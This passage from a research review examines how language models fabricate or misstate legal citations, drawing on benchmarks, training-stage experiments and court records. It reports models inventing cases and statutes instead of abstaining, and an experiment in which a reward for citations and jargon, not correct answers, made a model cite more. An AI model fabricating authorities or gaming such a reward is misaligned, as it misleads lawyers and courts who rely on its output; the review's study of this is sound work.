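Researchers can also ask for a citation they already know. *Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction* (2024) does this with Australian case law. In one version of the test, a model reads a short legal text and must supply the right citation from memory. Because every question has a real answer, a researcher could look up the correct case's citation count even when the model invents a citation.

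### Recovering the cases a court cited

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) also tests models against known answers. Its 23,646 test items are built from 1,000 American opinions from the past decade. In the main task, a model reads a lawyer's question based on an opinion and has to name the cases that the court cited. One question asks which cases support a New Jersey passenger after police searched the car without a warrant. The correct answers begin with ten New Jersey decisions and three from the U.S. Supreme Court, including *Terry v. Ohio*, the landmark case on stopping and frisking suspects. In a second task, the model sees two to four of the court's citations and has to name the rest.

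All 21 models worked closed-book. If a model gives *g* citations, the court cited *c* cases and *m* citations are on both lists, the score is

score = 100 × 2*m*/(*g* + *c*)

This is the F1 score, which falls when a model adds wrong citations or leaves out right ones. No model reached 7 out of 100 on either task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.80 for naming the court's cases and 6.35 for completing the list, while GPT-5 mini scored 1.81 and 1.67. The larger Llama 3.1 model did a little better than the smaller one on the first task, scoring 3.82 with 70 billion parameters and 1.47 with 8 billion. SaulLM-54B, which its developers trained specially on legal text, scored only 3.77.

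Chen and colleagues also measured how often the models named at least one specific case when they failed, which they call the Misleading Answer Rate. They counted any score of 40 or less as a failure and included a third task, in which the model identifies a case from its anonymised facts. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5 mini.

That name is too strong, because a citation missing from the court's list may be real and relevant. A lawyer who answered the New Jersey question with five good precedents that the court did not cite would score zero. The test has no human baseline, so it is hard to tell how far the models' single-digit scores fall below a competent lawyer's.

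An answer with no errors can still count as misleading if it leaves out too many cases. If a court cited 30 cases and a model named five of them and nothing else, it would score 100 × 10/35, or 29, below the cut-off of 40. A model that makes no mistakes must name more than a quarter of the court's list to avoid the label. The researchers also capped answers at 400 tokens, which leaves room for perhaps 15 or 20 full citations.

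The matching rule wrongly rejects some correct citations and accepts some incorrect ones. It compares reporter citations as text. One list of right answers gives a U.S. Supreme Court decision as 135 S. Ct. 1609, so a model that cited the decision only by its official citation, 575 U.S. 348, would get no credit. The rule also accepts any citation that contains the text of a right answer, so a citation to the wrong page, such as "392 U.S. 183", would match *Terry*, which is at 392 U.S. 1.

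Chen and colleagues had human reviewers sort a sample of the unmatched citations into four groups: authorities that don't exist or that nobody could verify, garbled citations to real authorities, real authorities that don't answer the question, and real ones that may be relevant. The paper does not say how many citations fell into each group, so the test gives no fabrication rate. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that many unmatched citations from the stronger models are real, since recent ChatGPT models fabricated only a few percent when they could cite any case, but this may well not hold for the small open models.

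There are also no results by court, state or citation count, although the data would support all three. Each question records its jurisdiction, and each right answer is a real citation. A researcher could look up these citations in a citation network and check whether the models recover *Terry* more often than the New Jersey decisions. This would measure how prominence affects recall, not fabrication. A higher rate for *Terry* might also partly reflect guessing, because *Terry* is an obvious default answer.

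### Checking citations and producing them

The models scored much higher when the question already contained a citation or asked about a single case. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at checking authorities than at producing them. The scoring explains much of this gap, because it gives 40 points out of 100 for several kinds of wrong answer. The bottom row of this table shows what a model would score if it objected to every citation, never supplied the right correction and always named the wrong case.

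| Model | Naming the court's cases | Finding a citation error | Identifying a case from its facts | Checking a cited case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8 | 44.9 | 41.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.8 | 55.0 | 74.0 | 88.3 |
| SaulLM-54B | 3.8 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.4 | 42.8 | 39.5 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.1 | 58.1 | 53.4 | 90.8 |
| Always wrong, with partial credit | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

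Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48 on finding citation errors, barely above the bottom row. Eighteen scored between 34 and 44 on identifying a case from its facts. Scores were higher on checking a cited case, but a model that approved every citation would get about 60. The wrong citations are also easy to spot. One question names and discusses a Utah decision about an estate, then asks whether the lawyer can cite a Kansas case against a hospital for the same rule. A model can answer correctly by noticing that the names don't match. This may be why DeepSeek's model, which is tiny by current standards, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 points.

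GPT-5 mini's score of 74 for identifying cases is harder to dismiss. It apparently recognised many decisions from their facts, yet recovered almost none of the citations in the main task. The theory predicts such a difference, because a model can connect a case with its facts without having learned its volume and page. However, the tasks also differ, since one has a single right answer and the other a long list.

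### Telling models not to guess

Chen and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt telling the model not to guess unless it was certain of the exact citation, and otherwise to say that it could not verify one. They tested three small open models on the two tasks about a court's citations.

| Model | Abstained: original prompt | Abstained: with instruction | Misleading Answer Rate: original | Misleading Answer Rate: with instruction |
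|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10.2% | 30.1% | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 37.3% | 100% | 62.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 1.7% | 100% | 98.3% |

Telling the models to name cases only if certain made two of them abstain more often, but none gave more correct answers. Hardly any answer was correct under either prompt, so these models would have done best to abstain every time. Llama still named cases in more than 60% of its answers, which Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring may explain.

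The exact percentages depend on which model marked the answers. GPT-4o mini marked the main test, and Qwen3-32B marked this one. Qwen3-14B scored 2.5 and 6.3 in the main test but about 0.1 here on the original prompts, though those prompts should have produced much the same answers. The comparison between the two prompts is more reliable because the same model marked both sets of answers. The researchers do not say whether the models abstained more on obscure law, which would have shown whether prominence predicts abstention.

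A second model may be a better safeguard than an instruction. In Demir's multiple-choice test, accepting the best chatbot's answer only when a separate model chose the same option halved the number of wrong citations. A person would review the questions on which the two models disagreed.

### Precedents and statutes in exam essays

A model that chooses its own authorities can also cite statutes, which neither Liu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues counted. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models wrote essays and an annotator checked every law and precedent they mentioned, finding hallucinations in 66.9% of mentions of precedents and 14.8% of mentions of laws. The hallucinations included quotations that contradicted the source, so these rates cover misstatement as well as fabrication. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more often than the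 other models.

Repetition in training text could explain the gap between laws and precedents. Courts, textbooks and websites constantly refer to the articles of the main codes, while precedents are far more numerous and most get little discussion. The study doesn't test this explanation. Articles also have an advantage unrelated to repetition, because their numbers run in sequence and a model can often guess that a given number exists.

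Criminal procedure had the fewest mentions of any subject, at 278, and the highest hallucination rate, at 41.4%. The models may have been less reliable on this subject, but the mix of laws and precedents could also explain the high rate. If laws and precedents in criminal procedure were each hallucinated at their overall rates, precedents would have to make up about half of the mentions to produce a rate of 41.4%. Comparing subjects fairly would require separate rates for laws and precedents in each one.

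### Newer models

Liu and colleagues' figures cover only the default models in free ChatGPT, up to November 2025. Their summary limits the conclusion to free and low-cost models, so the rise in GPT-5.1's fabrication rate may not apply to the models that law firms pay for. The most recent Anthropic and OpenAI models in LegalCiteBench are Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the somewhat newer Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It started with 950 questions, 250 of them about law, and another model asked follow-ups. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then searched for the source and checked whether it existed and supported the claim. About 60% of Opus 4.5's claims failed this check when the model had no web search, and about 30% failed when it did. About 30% of GPT-5.2's claims also failed with web search.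 These rates are averages across law, medicine, research and coding, so they are not estimates for legal questions. Like the Japanese figures, they also combine invented sources with real ones that do not support the claim.

Of these tests, Demir's has the newest models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, but they chose a holding from a list and so could not invent a citation. Apparently nobody has published a test in which models from the second half of 2026 supply their own legal authorities.

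## Comparing cities, countries and legal systems

Models made more errors about some US federal circuits than about others, but every circuit applies American federal law and cites cases in the same format. Other jurisdictions differ in language, how much has been written online about their law, and whether lawyers rely mainly on cases or on statutes. The last difference matters most here, because a network of citations between court decisions does not measure how prominent a statute is.

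### The same problems in three cities

Curran and colleagues used functionalism, a method from comparative law that starts with a practical problem and compares how each legal system solves it. For example, a tenant in any city may need to know how to recover a deposit that the landlord has kept, even if the relevant kind of law differs between cities. This method avoids the problem with testing models on all the statutes of California and New South Wales, which would compare bodies of law that differ in size and subject.

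The researchers took 100 problems from r/legaladvice, a forum on Reddit, with 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each one as a short scenario and a question, and removed words like "DMV" that would reveal the country. In late 2024 they told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that the problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. The researchers ran each question ten times and checked only the most frequent response. (Responses that recurred more often also tended to be more accurate.)

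This table shows the percentage of responses with an error. All rows except the second include minor errors.

| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 45 | 55 | 61 |
| Major errors only | 24 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45 | 57 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 58 | 55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48 | 49 | 63 |
| Employment | 43 | 48 | 41 |
| Family | 43 | 55 | 56 |
| Crime and traffic | 41 | 55 | 68 |
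| Housing | 55 | 61 | 79 |

Los Angeles's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The order of London and Sydney is less certain. With 300 responses per city, the gap between them is only six percentage points, with a standard error of about four. GPT-4o did slightly worse in London than in Sydney.

Gemini's error rates are misleadingly low because the prompt allowed a model to reply that no written law applied, and these replies stayed in the total without counting as errors. Gemini replied this way 75 times out of 300, and the other two models together did so 11 times out of 600. When Gemini named a law, it was wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for Claude and 54% for GPT-4o. Leaving out the "no law" replies raises the cities' rates to 50%, 61% and 68% but doesn't change their order.

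Only 1.4% of the responses cited a case, so the results provide almost no evidence on whether models invent more cases for Sydney than for Los Angeles. Most responses (88.5%) cited a statute, code or regulation. The cited law almost always existed, so most errors were wrong provisions or wrong summaries. In one minor error, a model correctly said that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1). The rule had been at (g)(1) before California amended the section, so the model may have recalled an older text correctly. In a major error, a model cited a New South Wales provision as allowing courts to issue arrest warrants for defendants who flee, but the provision is about offenders who challenge the loss of their parole.

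### Population and consolidated codes

Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions produce more online text about their laws, which gives models more to learn from. They compare California's 39 million people with New South Wales's 8 million. London doesn't fit this explanation. It is under the law of England and Wales, which have about 60 million people, so it should have had the fewest errors.

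Their data suggest another explanation, that models may more easily recall one code that many pages mention than a scattered set of statutes. California collects much of its law in a few large codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Four California codes accounted for 57% of the laws cited for Los Angeles, whereas London's top four laws accounted for 25%. For family problems in Los Angeles the models often needed only the California Family Code, but in London they had to choose between several Acts. This would explain why Los Angeles did better than London, but it also predicts that London would do worst, when in fact Sydney did.

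Three cities are too few to decide between these explanations. The problems may also favour Los Angeles, because they come from r/legaladvice, which has mostly American users. A question with "DMV" removed still came from someone living under American law, and American statutes may address such problems more directly.

The comparison within Sydney is more informative. Models made errors in 39% of their responses citing the Fair Work Act, a federal employment law that applies throughout Australia. They were wrong all 32 times they cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales. Part of this gap comes from the subject, since housing also had more errors than employment in the other two cities. But the difference between housing and employment was 12 or 13 points in those cities and 37 in Sydney, so the subject leaves about 25 points unexplained. The size of the jurisdiction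 may account for some of the remainder. Models may also be confusing the New South Wales act with those of several other Australian states, which have their own Residential Tenancies Acts with different section numbers.

That one Act also accounts for most of the gap between Sydney and London. Without those 32 responses, Sydney's error rate would be 56%. (This flatters Sydney, since London keeps its own worst statutes.)

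Comparing American states would be a better test of size, because they share a language and most of a legal tradition but range from under 600,000 people to 39 million. Little evidence is available. LLRX reports that in a 2025 test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, the accuracy of research tools fell by 14 points on surveys of the law in all fifty states. LLRX cites this figure as evidence that models struggle with both less common jurisdictions and complex tasks. A fifty-state survey involves both, so either could have caused the drop.

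### Wrong provisions are more common than invented ones

Studies of other countries' statutes also find that models rarely invent laws but often cite the wrong ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classifies 5,140 citations that 15 models gave in answers about Colombian law. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% were to a provision that did not exist. GPT-5.4 was right 90.3% of the time, and the weakest model 23.1%.

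Codes number their provisions sequentially, which helps keep invented provisions rare. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of legal errors, gives the example of a model citing Article 1300 of a civil code with only 1,260 articles. A model that picked a number between 1 and 1,300 at random would name an existing article 97% of the time, but a random page number would almost never be the first page of the case a model has named. A lack of knowledge therefore tends to produce misstatements about real articles when a model cites a code, and fabricated citations when it cites case law.

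*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models questions from Thai court decisions and checked every section they cited against a database of Thai statutes. In the closed-book test, the models cited 19,815 sections that did not exist. In 82% of these citations, the models had invented the law itself. The rest cited missing sections of real laws, but most citations to real laws gave a section that existed.

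In the same test, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory and invented none, while Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, invented 53% of its sections. Thailand has far less legal text online than the United States, and few other countries use its language, so the best models can now avoid inventing statutes even outside large English-speaking jurisdictions. They still often differ from the court on which sections apply. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model's citations from memory scored above 0.60 for overlap with the court's, although some of the extra sections the models cited may have been relevant.

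The Japanese bar exam essays allow a comparison between laws and precedents within one country. In these essays, 14.8% of mentions of laws were false, compared with 66.9% of mentions of precedents. The comparison is limited because OpenAI's o3 produced 80% of all the false mentions, and because a third of the essays came from prompts that included the text of relevant statutes, which would have reduced errors about laws.

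The totals in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* show that a larger share of precedents than of laws was false even in essays written without the statutes those prompts supplied. Essays written with the statutes contained 1,074 mentions of laws and precedents, 161 of them false. Even if all 1,074 had been correct mentions of laws, the false share of laws in the other essays would be 381 out of 1,501, or 25%. Even if all 161 false mentions had been precedents, and the only ones in those essays, the false share of precedents in the other essays would be 134 out of 280, or 48%.

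India, where courts follow precedent, provides a case-law example of the problem. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) asked models for at least five Indian cases on a legal issue, and every model, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, tended to invent some. The paper suggests this happened because the models had learned mostly from Western legal texts. That is plausible, but models of that period also invented American cases, and showing that they did worse on Indian law would require making the same request for both countries.

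### Provisions that change under the same number

A statute's text can also change while its number stays the same, which is rarely a problem with cases. A court may overrule a decision, but the words on page 668 of volume 466 of the *U.S. Reports* stay the same. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know Chinese statutes precisely enough to tell versions apart. It covers all 306 national statutes and their earlier versions, divided into 64,849 entries, some as small as one item in a list.

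In one task, the model sees the text of a provision and the law's name and version, and must give the article number. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro did best of ten models, with 58.8%. When the models also had to give the right paragraph, their average accuracy fell to about a third of what it was for the article alone. Even these scores may include some lucky guesses. One sample question quotes a passage beginning "This law is enacted to", which a model could place in Article 1 without having seen the statute.

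Chinese developers made the four best models. Every model answered questions about the same statutes, so the difficulty of Chinese law cannot explain this lead. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen the statutes more often in training, which fits the theory that repetition improves recall. But a developer's nationality does not reliably indicate how often its model saw them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max came fourth with only 24.1%, less than half the score of any model in the top three.

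Models also confused old and new versions of laws. Xu and colleagues asked Doubao, with web search enabled, for Article 11 of China's Administrative Litigation Law as it stood in June 2017. It gave the 1989 text of Article 11, which a 2014 revision had moved to Article 12.

This sort of change is common. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai decisions and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that lawmakers have since amended or repealed. The figure for the Supreme Court is 67.1%. They then gave 13 models the sections a court had relied on, either as they read at the time or as they read now. Using the current text lowered scores by 0.45 points out of 10 on questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, but made no difference where only the wording had changed.

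A high citation count can be a warning sign if the law has since been amended. Courts may have cited a section thousands of times before lawmakers rewrote it, and those decisions remain in the training text with the old rule. A model may then recall the old version more readily than the current one. A single count for the section number would make the section look safe, but researchers could partly correct for this by counting citations to each version separately.

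### Citation counts in a system built on codes

In civil-law countries such as Germany and Japan, codes are the main source of law. According to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), judges in such systems apply written rules directly to the facts, and comparison with earlier cases matters less, at least in exams. Courts still cite earlier decisions, but a network of those citations leaves out the codes, which users need most.

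A researcher can instead draw arrows from decisions to the provisions they cite. This gives each provision an in-degree, but PageRank adds little. Suppose decisions cite only provisions, and provisions cite nothing. No decision is then better cited than another, so all have the same score, *c*, and the score of provision *i* is

PR(*i*) = *c* + *d* Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ *c*/out(*j*)

This is a citation count that gives less weight to decisions that cite many provisions. It can't distinguish a citation in a landmark decision from one in a routine decision, although PageRank was used to make that distinction.

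In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) used a network of this kind to select the 100 provisions that appear in the most German court decisions. They asked 32 models to recite each provision from its number, and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched the official text. Claude Opus 5 scored 90 and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini scored 8.

They also tested the 100 provisions that model answers to public-law exam questions cite most often. The exam list can overlap with the list of provisions courts cite most, but 21 of the 32 models did better on the exam list. Frequent citation by courts therefore did not guarantee better recall than importance in legal education. One provision in the test, section 154 of the code of administrative court procedure, determines who pays the costs of a case. Courts must settle costs in nearly every judgment, so they cite such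 rules constantly, while writers of textbooks and websites have less reason to discuss them. The length of the provisions may also affect the scores.

Neither list includes rarely cited provisions, so the test can't show whether recall falls as citations become scarcer. The database that Zubaer and colleagues used contains 106,354 provisions from German federal law alone, so a test could include many obscure ones. In such a test, citation counts could predict whether a model recites a provision correctly, but they would be little help in determining whether a cited provision exists.

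## Experiments that vary obscurity and the demand for citations

A model that invents a case on an obscure point may be unable to recall a real one, or its training may have taught it to supply a citation whenever a user seems to want one. Comparing finished chatbots cannot separate these causes, because both may affect every chatbot. Naboulsi therefore varied how obscure the right answer was, how far the model's training had gone, and whether the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and the method of analysis before questioning any model.

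### The questions, models and prompts

The 900 questions are split equally among US federal case law, science and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions concern a well-known work, 100 concern an obscure one, and 100 have no correct citation. The well-known legal works are 50 Supreme Court decisions with at least 100 later citations and 50 court of appeals decisions with at least 50. The obscure ones are district court decisions with 2 to 49 citations. For the questions with no correct citation, Naboulsi searched four databases to make sure that nothing similar existed.

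A base model, trained only to predict text, may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Post-training turns it into a chatbot. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference optimisation then trains the model to favour answers like those a judge preferred. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

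Naboulsi used three series of open-weight models (which anyone can download) whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The series are Tülu 3 8B and Tülu 3 70B, which both start from Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 13B. The labels 8B, 70B and 13B give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

Each of the twelve copies answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone. Another asked for at least two academic citations, and a third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. The last didn't mention sources but asked for at least three detailed paragraphs, to check whether longer answers alone lead to more fabrication. This produced 43,200 responses.

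Naboulsi reasoned that a model is about equally unable to cite an obscure work it has not learned and a work that does not exist. If inability were the whole explanation, fabrication should be similar for both groups. If training rewarded fabrication, the increase in fabrication from one training stage to the next should be steepest for the obscure real works. This second prediction does not strictly follow, because a reward for including citations would encourage fabrication on any question the model could not answer, whether or not a real work existed.

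### Post-training makes models cite

For the obscure real works, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. After Naboulsi added three more models, the estimated share across all fifteen rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

Much of the increase comes from the models including citations in more of their responses. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published counts and exclude responses that had no citations or whose citations nobody could verify.

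| Series | Responses with a citation: base | Final | Responses with a fabrication: base | Final | Fabrication among citing responses: base | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% | 76% | 3% | 49% | 64% | 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% | 80% | 9% | 53% | 44% | 66% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19% | 84% | 9% | 41% | 49% | 48% |

In two of the three series, a response with citations was no more likely to contain a fabrication after post-training than before. The base models' citations were already unreliable, but there were few of them. (The comparison is rough, because base and final models may have cited works on different questions.)

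About 60 to 70% of the rise in each series had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. If the sample answers contain citations, imitating them could teach a model to cite without teaching it the cited works. The two Tülu series also provide evidence that fabrication comes partly from an inability to recall real works. They share a post-training recipe, but the larger model, which has probably learned more works, fabricated in 41% of responses and the smaller one in 53%.

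In twelve models, the odds of fabrication grew about 22-fold for well-known real works and 26-fold for obscure ones between the base and final stages. Chance could explain the difference, so the test did not show the predicted concentration on obscure works. With fifteen models, the odds rose slightly less for obscure works than for well-known ones. Naboulsi had planned to use 23 models, and estimates that the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve models and an 83% chance with fifteen.

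The result also depends on using odds to measure the rise in fabrication. In percentage points, the rise was 52 for obscure works and about 39 for well-known ones, because the obscure works started from a slightly higher rate. Percentage points are more useful to someone who wants to know how many more responses will be wrong, but the pre-registered test used odds.

### The effect of asking for citations

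Changing only the prompt had a clearer effect. When the prompt asked for citations, the estimated fabrication rate in post-trained models rose 39.5 points, from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the three original base models, it fell 8.3 points, from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. The difference between these changes (the interaction) was 47.8 points, and 42.5 points in law alone. A model has the same stored knowledge under both prompts, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the rise.

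Longer answers are not the main reason either, since post-trained models had a rate of about 45% when the prompt asked for three paragraphs. The fall in base models is less general. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which Naboulsi added later, had a rate that rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi could not explain why it behaved like a post-trained model.

The rise in fabrication among post-trained models is consistent with the theory of rewarded guessing, which suggests that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but ordinary instruction-following could also produce it. A model asked for two sources it cannot check will often invent them to comply, even if training never rewarded fabrication. Naboulsi concedes that the experiment cannot rule this out.

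Part of the rise also occurs because a response with more citations has more chances to contain a fabricated one. In the fifteen models, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for the interaction from 6.75 to 2.28.

Naboulsi trained a scoring model on four surface features of citations, including their number, to see what a poorly designed reward might favour. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's response higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations. A reward based on citation counts would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. The study provides no evidence that developers used such a reward.

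### Errors in the measurements

A language model with web search judged the 31,980 citations that databases could not confirm. Partway through, it began to search less, and the share of judgments it made without any checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9%. The share of citations it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49%, and stayed at about 50% even after its searching recovered. Further tests found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, and mostly no sign of such a difference between prompts. Comparisons between stages or prompts are therefore more reliable than the fabrication rates themselves.

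Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to check the judge. In a sample of 150, the judge was right about 48 of the 60 citations it had called fabricated. Eight of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed turned out to be fabricated, so the judge re-examined 6,852 confirmed citations. Without that correction, the 47.8-point interaction would be 33.5 points, still large.

The judge could only answer "real", "fabricated" or "unverifiable", so the study did not measure misstatements of real works, although it had set out to. All the models date from 2024 and have between 8 and 72 billion parameters. The results may not apply to the much stronger closed models of late 2026.

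### The results for case law

For base and post-trained models combined, 18% of responses to legal questions contained a fabrication when the prompt was the question alone. The rate was 54% when the prompt also asked for citations, 22% when it asked for a long answer, and 8% when it allowed the model to express uncertainty.

The paper does not report legal results for the three groups of questions, but its regression coefficients allow an estimate. For a typical question about a well-known case, the log-odds of fabrication at the final stage are

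−2.78 + 3(0.88) − 1.59 + 3(0.35) = −0.68

The first number is the starting point for well-known scientific works, and the second adds the effect of three stages of training. The other two adjust the level and the slope for law. Converting the result to a probability gives 1/(1 + *e*^0.68), or 34%. The same method gives the other figures in this table, which are averages over the four prompts.

| Subject | Well-known work | Obscure work | No correct citation |
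|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34% | 38% | 80% |
| Science | 47% | 59% | 67% |
| Medicine | 48% | 72% | 83% |

In law, obscurity adds only four points, which could be chance, whereas having no correct citation adds 46. The obscurity comparison is the study's closest test of whether a case's prominence predicts fabrication.

The design may have hidden a larger effect. The citation prompt asked for "academic citations" with authors and a venue, even on legal questions, so a model that named a famous case correctly but added an invented law review article would count as fabricating. The group also describes only the work the question is about, not the other works the model cites.

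The judge could not search CourtListener, and Naboulsi suspects that it often confirmed a case's name without checking the reporter citation. If mismatched citations are more common for obscure cases, missing them would have narrowed the measured gap. A court of appeals decision with 50 citations may also be too obscure for an 8-billion-parameter model, even though it was in the well-known group.

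Naboulsi divided the well-known works into two tiers to measure the effect of being canonical, but did not report results by tier. In law, the tiers are the Supreme Court and the courts of appeals, so results by tier could not have separated the effect of a case's citation count from the effect of its court.

### Rewarding citations directly

Naboulsi concludes that proving that a reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) made such a change in *Better Call Reward*, where they trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers.

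The average number of citations per response rose about elevenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609, while responses became less than twice as long. The share of responses that gave a yes-or-no answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. The drop may be partly because the model had to put its answer last and reached its 256-token limit first.

In a smaller test, Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses. Five were "Boxx v. Long", and another was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*. They did not look the names up in a case database, so the experiment does not show how many of the added citations are fabricated or whether obscurity matters. It does show, in a single training run, that a reward can make a small model cite more.

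### Rare facts that models store but fail to recall

A model may be unable to state a fact because it never learned it, or because it learned it but cannot recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They gave 13 models the text leading up to each fact and counted the fact as stored if a model could usually complete the passage or answer a question placed after it. They then tested recall by asking about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions.

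Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning first, it could recall 85% of the stored popular facts but 63% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Rarity can therefore predict errors even when the model has stored the answer. Case law may be different, since the page number of an uncited district court decision probably appears far less often in training text than most facts on Wikipedia.

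*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supports the idea that models store some facts they can't access. Giving a model the first token of the answer fixed about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also fix, compared with 27 to 34% of the rest. Badhe and colleagues point out that common sampling methods can also keep a model from producing a rare fact, because they discard low-probability tokens, which may include the correct one.

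Post-training may make recall worse. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, tested pairs of base and post-trained models on the areas of places, which are arbitrary numbers like page numbers. Given the same unfinished sentence as a prompt, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the right area for 88% of places and the post-trained version for 58%. With repeated attempts, the right answer appeared at least once for 95% of places before post-training and 69% after. The older Gemma 2 27B lost only eight percentage points, so the size of the loss depends on how the developer trained the model.

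*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related change in confidence. The study tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. Post-training lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points and made near-certain errors 10 to 35 times as common. An error counted as near-certain if the answer's tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Correct near-certain answers also became more common, so the share of near-certain answers that were wrong is a fairer measure. That share rose from 3 or 4% to between 11 and 26%, according to the published counts.

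These errors were most common for less popular subjects. The chat format explains only some of the increase, because post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models when given the same prompts. About two-thirds of the errors persisted when Huang and colleagues sampled more answers. Checking for self-contradiction, as Dahl and colleagues did for holdings, would miss many of these errors.

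These experiments complicate Naboulsi's comparison of training stages, which is most reliable if a model's incentives change while its ability to recall works stays roughly the same. If post-training also weakens recall, some of the increase in fabrication that appears to come from changed incentives is due to weaker recall.

A model may still contain information that could help it avoid fabricating citations. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B as it wrote citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation from new questions, the classifier identified the fabricated one 89% of the time. A classifier based on how likely the base model was to cite anything for the question, a rough measure of the question's difficulty, was right only 52% of the time. These results do not show that the model represents which citations are false, but post-training could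 perhaps use the same signal to encourage abstention.

### How much obscurity explains

Obscurity can explain why a model fails to give the right citation, but not why it gives a false one instead of abstaining. Naboulsi's results by group and prompt, pooled across all three subjects and all twelve models, show how much that depends on the request.

| Responses with a fabrication | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty allowed | Length requested |
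|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known work | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Obscure work | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| No correct citation | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

When the prompt contained only the question, models fabricated nearly twice as often for obscure works as for well-known ones. But they fabricated more when asked for citations about a well-known work than when asked only the question about an obscure one. Requesting citations also narrowed the gap between obscure and well-known works from 13 points to six, probably in part because a model that could name the famous work still had to find a second source. When the prompt allowed uncertainty, models fabricated less often for obscure works than for well-known ones.

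When questions had no correct citation, letting the models express uncertainty reduced fabrication by three-quarters without giving them any new knowledge. Most of that fabrication was therefore avoidable.

Obscurity alone predicts invented citations moderately well when the model and the prompt stay the same, but poorly when they vary. In these models, a lawyer's request for supporting cases would probably raise the risk of invented citations more than the obscurity of the relevant decisions would, and the risk would be highest if no relevant decision existed.

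## Court filings and research tools in use

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026, courts around the world had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material made up by AI. These decisions cover only the errors that someone noticed. Some of the errors came from research tools with retrieval, which vendors sell as a remedy for invented cases.

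### Who keeps lists of filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the largest list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on content an AI had made up, usually citations. He also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Each entry gives the court, the date, who was responsible, the type of error, the penalty and, if known, the AI tool.

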